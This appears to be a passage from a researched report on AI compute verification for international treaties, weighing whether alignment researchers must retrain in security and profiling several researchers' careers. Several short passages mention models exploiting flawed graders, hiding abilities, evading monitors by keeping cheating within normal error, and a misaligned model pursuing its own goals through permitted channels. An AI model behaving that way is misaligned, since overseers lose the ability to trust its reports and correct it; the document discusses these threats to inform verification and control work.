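That makes 8 of 13 authors. Someone who saw only this table might conclude that verification is a branch of alignment research.

But an affiliation doesn't reliably show what a person knows. Kimpson, the signals specialist, counts as an alignment affiliate only because of MATS. Gabriel Kulp is listed under Intelligence Security Laboratories in the paper, under RAND in the AViD program and under MATS in the summary of the same workshop. If the table were based on the summary, the count of alignment affiliates would be nine.

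A paper's subject doesn't establish what its authors trained in either. Cankaya and four colleagues filed their paper on network taps under cryptography and security, but that category describes only the problem they worked on.

The large share of people from alignment organizations has at least two possible explanations, and the author count fits both equally well. Their skills may suit the work. Or they may have started first because they were already worried about AI and had colleagues and funders who shared the worry, when hardware engineers had little reason to think about AI treaties.

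FlashProve, the system for proving a model's answers, suggests that who does verification work now depends a good deal on who arrived first. Anthropic could pay for the expertise it wanted, and it brought in outside cryptographers. Karvonen and colleagues chose a method for *DiFR* that they could test on open models with ordinary software. In each case the researchers' background fits the method, but it may also have determined which method they tried.

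## Whether alignment researchers bring useful skills or must retrain

People from alignment organizations have written much of the research on verification, but that may only be because they started working on it first. Two arguments address more directly whether their experience helps, and both are easier to judge one premise at a time.

### The argument that they must retrain

1. When verification fails, the main cause will be tampering by a capable adversary.
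2. Learning to prevent such tampering takes years of practice in security.
3. Most alignment researchers have not had that practice.

If all this is true, most alignment researchers would have to retrain before they could help much. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the field of AI verification started in 2020 with a paper that called for established expertise in computer security, hardware and cryptography.

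Tampering could defeat many of the checks, for example by faking a chip's readings. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a two-day workshop for about 40 people in Berkeley, warns that it is easy to underestimate what great powers can do in a cyberattack.

But verification can fail in other ways. In December 2024, after months of surveying verification mechanisms, Scher wrote that the problem had seemed harder the deeper the work went. Scher cited training spread over distant sites, progress in algorithms, and the need to withstand state-level adversaries. Only the last is mainly a security problem. Better algorithms can make a cap on training useless even if every seal is intact and every chip reports accurately.

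*AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, doesn't settle whether it takes years to learn to prevent tampering. It stresses the "security mindset", a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. This habit takes time and practice to develop, and the guide warns that AI specialists don't have that time because the problems are urgent. But it also advises people early in their careers to develop expertise quickly in one subfield, such as a particular method of hardware verification.

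The two pieces of advice are compatible if a narrow specialty takes months to learn and broad competence takes years. Someone could learn to design a good seal for a network tap without being able to defend a whole data center. But an attacker could bypass the seal and get in through the tap's power supply, so someone with broader experience would have to review the design.

The defenses also don't have to be perfect. In a draft design for a verification system, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, so a verifier can deter it whenever:

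chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If exposure would harm a state ten times as much as a secret training run would benefit it, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. If each month of cheating carries an independent 2% risk of exposure, the risk over three years is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. Several mediocre layers of defense might therefore be enough, and people without elite security skills could build some of them.

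This is only partly reassuring. Cankaya points out that a state can secretly rehearse its attacks on a replica of the equipment and use only those that work reliably. A real attack would still have to get through every layer at once, but the state's risk in any given month could be much lower than tests by friendly colleagues suggest.

Most alignment researchers probably lack practical security experience. 80,000 Hours finds that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on experience of security, and that some don't notice when their ideas overlap with existing security work. That finding is about leaders rather than researchers in general, but people who spend their days training models probably don't have much more.

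Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is too strong. A verification project needs people who can prevent tampering, but not everyone on the project needs that skill. The argument does establish that alignment researchers should not try to build a verification system by themselves.

### The argument that their skills carry over

1. What the verifier checks is a machine-learning computation.
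2. To know how someone could disguise or misdescribe that computation, you have to know how training works.
3. Alignment researchers know how training works.

If so, they bring useful skills. The description of what the verifier checks fits re-running a job or auditing a research project much better than it fits counting chips or examining a seal, which don't involve checking a computation.

Knowledge of training matters a great deal when there is a computation to check. For example, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secret project loses each new copy of its model before it can finish moving it to other machines. The transfer time is easy to calculate from the size of the file and the speed of the cable, but choosing the interval also requires knowing what a developer must save to resume training and how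 much of it the developer could do without.

An exchange in the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* shows how much hands-on experience can matter. One commenter argued that exact re-runs would require companies to rebuild and freeze almost all their software, which would slow honest work and drive it onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya, who had run tests on this, replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but still expected training to be much harder.

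However, Cankaya is a physicist by training, and knowledge of inference software settled the point. This weakens the argument that alignment researchers' skills carry over, because most of the useful knowledge is machine-learning engineering, which engineers at AI companies know at least as well. The clearest exceptions are finding abilities that a model hides and judging whether an AI inspector is trustworthy.

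The two arguments are therefore compatible, because an alignment researcher can have useful knowledge of training and still be unable to secure the device that depends on that knowledge.

### Deceptive models and hostile states

Alignment researchers may also have an advantage because they have practice with opponents that cheat. Someone who has watched a model exploit a flawed grader will not take a good score at face value, and a verifier needs the same suspicion. One commenter on Cankaya's draft describes a prover that keeps its cheating within the range of ordinary errors and lets the verifier learn from false alarms to ignore warnings. A researcher who has set the threshold on a monitor for misbehaving models would recognize the problem.

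A hostile state is a different kind of opponent from a deceptive model, though. In the talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Robert Trager of Oxford says computer scientists usually use "verification" to mean examining a system that they control. Most alignment research also examines systems that the researcher controls. A researcher can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and change its internal activity to see what happens, but nobody can do that to a government. A state can also bribe an inspector or replace a component before it reaches the building, and studying deceptive models doesn't teach anyone how to prevent either.

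Deterrence also works differently. A government that signs a treaty usually has something to lose if others catch it cheating. Another commenter on the draft observes that a misaligned model might not value futures in which it gets caught. The loss from getting caught in the formula above would then be zero, so the risk would not deter the model. An alignment researcher used to planning for such models might insist on making every violation impossible, when an affordable chance of detection would be enough to deter a state.

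The same commenter raises a case where alignment experience would be more useful. Suppose the prover is honest, but one of its models is pursuing its own goals through channels it has permission to use. The records would accurately describe what the chips computed, so every hash would match, and a security engineer might find nothing wrong. Someone would have to read what the model was doing and understand why it was suspicious.

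AI control is the branch of AI safety closest to this work. It aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Its researchers treat the model as an attacker inside the organization and look for ways it could get around their safeguards, so they probably have less to learn than researchers who study reward models. But 80,000 Hours urges security professionals to move into AI control because they already know how to break and defend systems. If AI control itself needs more security expertise, experience in it is unlikely to fully substitute for a security career.

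### Is AI easier to learn than security?

80,000 Hours says AI security is a much better fit for people who already have security experience, because it is much easier to pick up the relevant AI context than to become good at security quickly. It says the AI knowledge these jobs need is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves or learn it at work. Its guide lists verification among the areas with the most acute demand.

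This is an informed judgment, but the guide doesn't report how long people took to make either move. The guide is also partly meant to recruit security professionals, who are more likely to apply if they believe they can learn the rest easily. Its judgment matches Chaver's survey of shortages, but the two sources aren't fully independent, since the guide lists Chaver among the people who helped with it.

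The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because it sets a conceptual understanding of AI against practical skill in security. Concepts are easy to learn in both fields. An alignment researcher can learn what secure boot is in an afternoon, just as a security engineer can learn what a training step is. But becoming good at training large models takes years, as does becoming good at security engineering.

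For engineering jobs, the uneven comparison is often the right one, and 80,000 Hours is very probably correct about them. A firmware engineer who builds a network tap needs to know how much data will pass through it and which messages matter, but never has to train a model. An alignment researcher would have to learn to write firmware to do the same job.

The answer is less clear for research, which the guide describes as especially valuable when it combines hands-on security experience with an understanding of modern machine learning. *DiFR*, the method for checking a model's answers despite rounding noise, required both. Karvonen and colleagues had to know inference software well enough to see the use of a shared random seed, which a security engineer with only a conceptual grasp of AI might have missed. They also had to consider how someone could cheat, and so recognize that a valid fingerprint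 doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, a point many machine-learning engineers would have missed.

Another reason to think security is harder to learn, at least alone, is that beginners' mistakes are harder to notice. A serious bug in a training run often makes the results visibly worse, so a beginner gets some feedback within hours. A weak lock seems to work until a skilled person attacks it, and skilled attackers are scarce, so the beginner who designed it may get no feedback at all.

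### What AI coding agents change

AI can now do much of the security work that used to take people a long time to learn. 80,000 Hours recounts that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole previous year after Anthropic gave them access to its model Mythos in 2026. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with its abilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. Miyazono (2025) suggested in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that AI could soon make up for the shortage of formal verification specialists.

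One employer's requirements suggest that an alignment researcher with a good coding agent would still need to retrain. Security Level 5, a lab that designs data centers to withstand attacks by states, takes research fellows through MATS, the alignment training program. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists as essential both comfort with highly automated tools such as Claude Code and at least three years in security engineering, infrastructure engineering or something similar. It lists AI research experience only as preferred.

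That is a single program, and it seeks future leaders rather than junior staff. But there is a good reason to ask for both. When an agent finds a way to break into a device, anyone can check the result by running the attack. When an agent reports that a device is secure, a beginner has no comparable test. Agents therefore help beginners more with attacking software than with defending it. They also help less with work on physical equipment, such as installing a tap or checking an enclosure for tampering.

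Formal verification is a partial exception, because a computer can check the proof, though not whether it proves the right thing.

Agents also help people moving in the other direction. A security engineer can ask one to set up a small training run, explain why it failed and try again, all in one evening. If this makes it easier for others to learn about training, it reduces alignment researchers' main advantage. The adversary also has agents, so the standard defenders must meet keeps rising while newcomers learn.

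### Three people who left alignment research

Few alignment researchers have moved into verification, but their careers provide some evidence. Three of the best-documented researchers have worked on MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

Lisa Thiergart has moved furthest into security. In 2023, Thiergart worked in MATS on activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, a Foresight Institute biography from that year, Thiergart managed theoretical and experimental alignment research at MIRI. In February 2024, Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team, which worked on verification and AI security.

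By May 2025, Thiergart was co-leading the Security Level 5 Task Force, at the time a group of about 40 people from across the industry, according to the conference talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). Security Level 5 means security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Thiergart now runs the lab of the same name, which is building prototype data centers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the first version of the lab's standard.

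This involved a good deal of retraining. Thiergart became a doctoral student in AI security at Oxford, according to a later Foresight Institute biography. The work has brought together more than 100 security engineering specialists. Thiergart's career therefore shows that someone from alignment can lead a security project, but not that they can do so without security engineers. The lab mainly aims to protect AI companies from attack, although its research includes verification and attestation.

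Aaron Scher earned a degree in psychology in 2022, then spent a year learning about AI safety and helping the field grow. Scher began independent alignment research in MATS in the summer of 2023, and later managed four research teams that worked on interpretability and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. MIRI hired Scher in July 2024. Five months later, Scher and Thiergart published their long survey of verification mechanisms.

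Five months is quick, and it was possible partly because Scher was comparing mechanisms rather than building them. That work requires broad reading and good judgment about what could go wrong. Scher says one theme of the survey was that low-tech methods with a lot of access can often replace high-tech methods with little access. A person can reach that conclusion without being able to design a chip, and using low-tech methods reduces the number of chip designers that a treaty would need.

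Scher has also worked with people who have the missing skills. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) has more than 20 authors, including Scher, specialists in security studies and a researcher at a center for nuclear nonproliferation. Scher was still working on verification at MIRI in July 2026, when MIRI published *International Coordination and the AI Off-Switch with Aaron Scher* (2026).

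Peter Barnett studied physics and published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids before joining the first MATS cohort in 2022. Barnett then worked at a research center in Berkeley on reward learning, in which an AI system infers what people want it to do. In December 2022 Barnett moved to MIRI, at first to work on technical alignment. Barnett has since studied the limitations of AI evaluations and their role in regulation, and now focuses on strategy and governance plans, according to MATS's *Peter Barnett*. Of the three, Barnett probably needed the least retraining, because evaluating models is close to alignment research.

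None of them had been an alignment researcher for long. Thiergart and Scher each changed direction about a year after starting, and Barnett after perhaps two or three. They had less to give up than someone with ten years in the field, and they had recently shown that they could learn a new subject quickly. These examples are also subject to a selection effect, since staff pages don't list people who tried to move and failed.

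### People who came by other routes

Adam Karvonen, the lead author of *DiFR*, published several papers on interpretability before working on inference checks, but also has a background in manufacturing and software. Karvonen began in machine shops, programming the tools that cut metal parts and later industrial robots. Karvonen then spent almost two years at Galois, leading the development of tools that use language models to rewrite code safely and formally verify it. Karvonen was publishing on interpretability by January 2024 and joined MATS that April, about a year and a half before *DiFR*.

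Karvonen's work on verification could therefore draw on engineering experience that most alignment researchers don't have, though outsiders can't tell how much each part of Karvonen's background contributed. Karvonen also still does alignment research. Recent posts cover models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, and limits on uploads that would make it harder to steal a model's weights. *DiFR* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. A researcher can evidently take up verification without giving up alignment work.

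Cankaya came from physics and then studied AI hardware and its supply chains, with Scher and Mauricio Baker as mentors. One of these mentors, a former alignment researcher, was helping Cankaya enter the field within about two years of starting alignment research. To fill gaps in knowledge, Cankaya included questions for specialists throughout the draft design and published it hoping that experts in security, engineering and international policy would correct its mistakes. Asking experts is much faster than retraining, provided that they reply and Cankaya can tell who is right.

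David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, used to design video games and led the design of the strategy game Teamfight Tactics. Abecassis studied competition between the United States and China in MATS, with Thiergart as mentor, before joining the team. Designing a game that millions of players will try to exploit may be good preparation for writing treaty rules. Abecassis's career at least shows that people can draft such rules without having been alignment researchers.

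Others come from hardware and security. Two people from the company TamperSec attended the Berkeley workshop. A researcher known as Guy leads the data-center project at Security Level 5. He previously worked on vulnerabilities in embedded devices, software for high-performance hardware and the geometry of language models. People with this combination are rare, and 80,000 Hours says they are in especially high demand.

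### Four roles and what each requires

Whether someone must retrain depends mostly on which job they want.

| Role | Example | What an alignment researcher would have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | The Security Level 5 standard | What attackers can do, existing security standards, how long construction and purchasing take |
| Research on checks | *DiFR* | Chip arithmetic, inference software, statistics for data that an opponent influences |
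| Building devices | Amodo's network taps | Circuit design, firmware, data-center networks, manufacturing |
| Attacking devices | Lucid Computing's test site | How to find flaws in firmware and chips, and how to tamper with equipment unnoticed |

Alignment researchers would need the least retraining to do research on checks. Except in cryptography, a researcher who already runs open models could contribute within weeks and learn the rest on the job. The main adjustment is to assume that the prover has read the paper describing the check and will choose whatever data suits it best.

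People can start setting requirements almost as quickly, but doing it well is harder. The first version of the Thiergart and colleagues standard concentrates on work that organizations must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Alignment research doesn't teach people how long it takes to build a room that leaks no radio signals. A newcomer can ask specialists, but has to know enough to ask the right ones. Mistakes are also expensive, because other people will spend years building what the document requires.

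Building devices requires alignment researchers to learn the most and lets them reuse the least of what they already know. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya asks for specialists in reconfigurable chips, data-center networks, optical components and analog circuits, as well as people who have built hardware for high-frequency trading. The listed role closest to alignment research is machine-learning systems engineer, although Cankaya also welcomes people with related skills who learn fast.

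An alignment researcher could still help a team of builders. Amodo is making a pilot system that combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A machine-learning researcher could run the *DiFR* part within weeks. The same person would need years to learn how to design the taps, and Amodo already employs people who can do it.

Attacking verification methods also divides into machine-learning work and hardware work. Lucid Computing now runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat these methods. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. An alignment researcher could soon help with the machine-learning attacks, such as disguising a training job as inference or exploiting the tolerance for rounding errors. A newcomer would need years of practice with the hardware to extract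 a key from a chip.

These times are rough estimates, because nobody has measured how long such moves take. They also assume the person can learn from experienced colleagues, which may be optimistic in a field this small. 80,000 Hours warns that many AI safety organizations have few staff with practical security experience.

### What alignment research loses

When an alignment researcher moves to verification full time, the loss to alignment research depends on what that person was working on. *Returning to ARC*, by a researcher who is rejoining the Alignment Research Center, argues that many current approaches could fail together. One large group tries to shape what models learn from training. None of those approaches will work if very capable models learn to behave well in training only because it serves other goals, however developers arrange the training. In that case, losing one of the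 many people in that group would matter less than losing one of the few who are trying something different.

MIRI argues that verification gives alignment research more time. In its 2025 research agenda, it proposes an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development everywhere. It warns that the field might need decades of dedicated research before development could safely resume. Without a halt, alignment researchers may run out of time, but a halt would achieve little if too few of them remained to do that research.

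Chaver makes the related point that security work in general matters most if nobody solves alignment before AI becomes dangerously capable. Chaver also gives the opposing view, that a superintelligent AI would get past any security, so people should work only on alignment. This objection is weaker against verification than against most security work, because a treaty like MIRI's draft is meant to stop anyone from building such a system. The verification equipment would have to withstand governments and weaker AI.

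Researchers are divided on moving people out of alignment research. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who favors regulation, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he would prefer less research on alignment. On that view, little or nothing is lost when researchers leave the field. Geoffrey Irving thinks that AI progress should slow down now and that safety researchers should shift to government, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview. In *Reflections on AISI*, however, Irving describes leaving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to start an alignment research organization.

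The small size of the verification field is an argument for moving. If its contributors really do the work of only 7 to 15 full-time staff, ten more people could roughly double it. The time they spend learning is an argument against. Suppose someone has *T* years in which their work can still make a difference and spends *r* of them retraining. To make up for the lost time, each remaining year in verification must be worth more than a year of alignment research by a factor of:

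T ÷ (T − r)

If *T* is four years and retraining takes three months, the factor is about 1.07, which is easy to reach. If retraining takes three years, the factor is 4. *Security Level 5* predicts that its technology will be necessary within one or two years, so three years of retraining would finish too late. The formula overstates the loss for people who do useful work while they learn, but it favors moving into verification research over learning to design chips. A treaty that lasted for decades would change the answer, because its inspectors would have time to retrain in almost any field.

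Researchers may also move for poor reasons. In an old forum comment about grants, Scher suggested that people might switch fields too often as different topics come into fashion, and admitted to probably wanting to switch too much.

Hiring engineers can often fill the same job with less loss to alignment research. An engineer who leaves an AI company's training team for verification knows as much about training as most alignment researchers, and usually gives up no alignment research. A security engineer gives up none either and has the skills that take longest to learn. But these engineers are hard to recruit, because AI companies pay a lot and many engineers have never considered working on a treaty that does not yet exist. Some alignment researchers, by contrast, are already looking for a way to help slow AI down.
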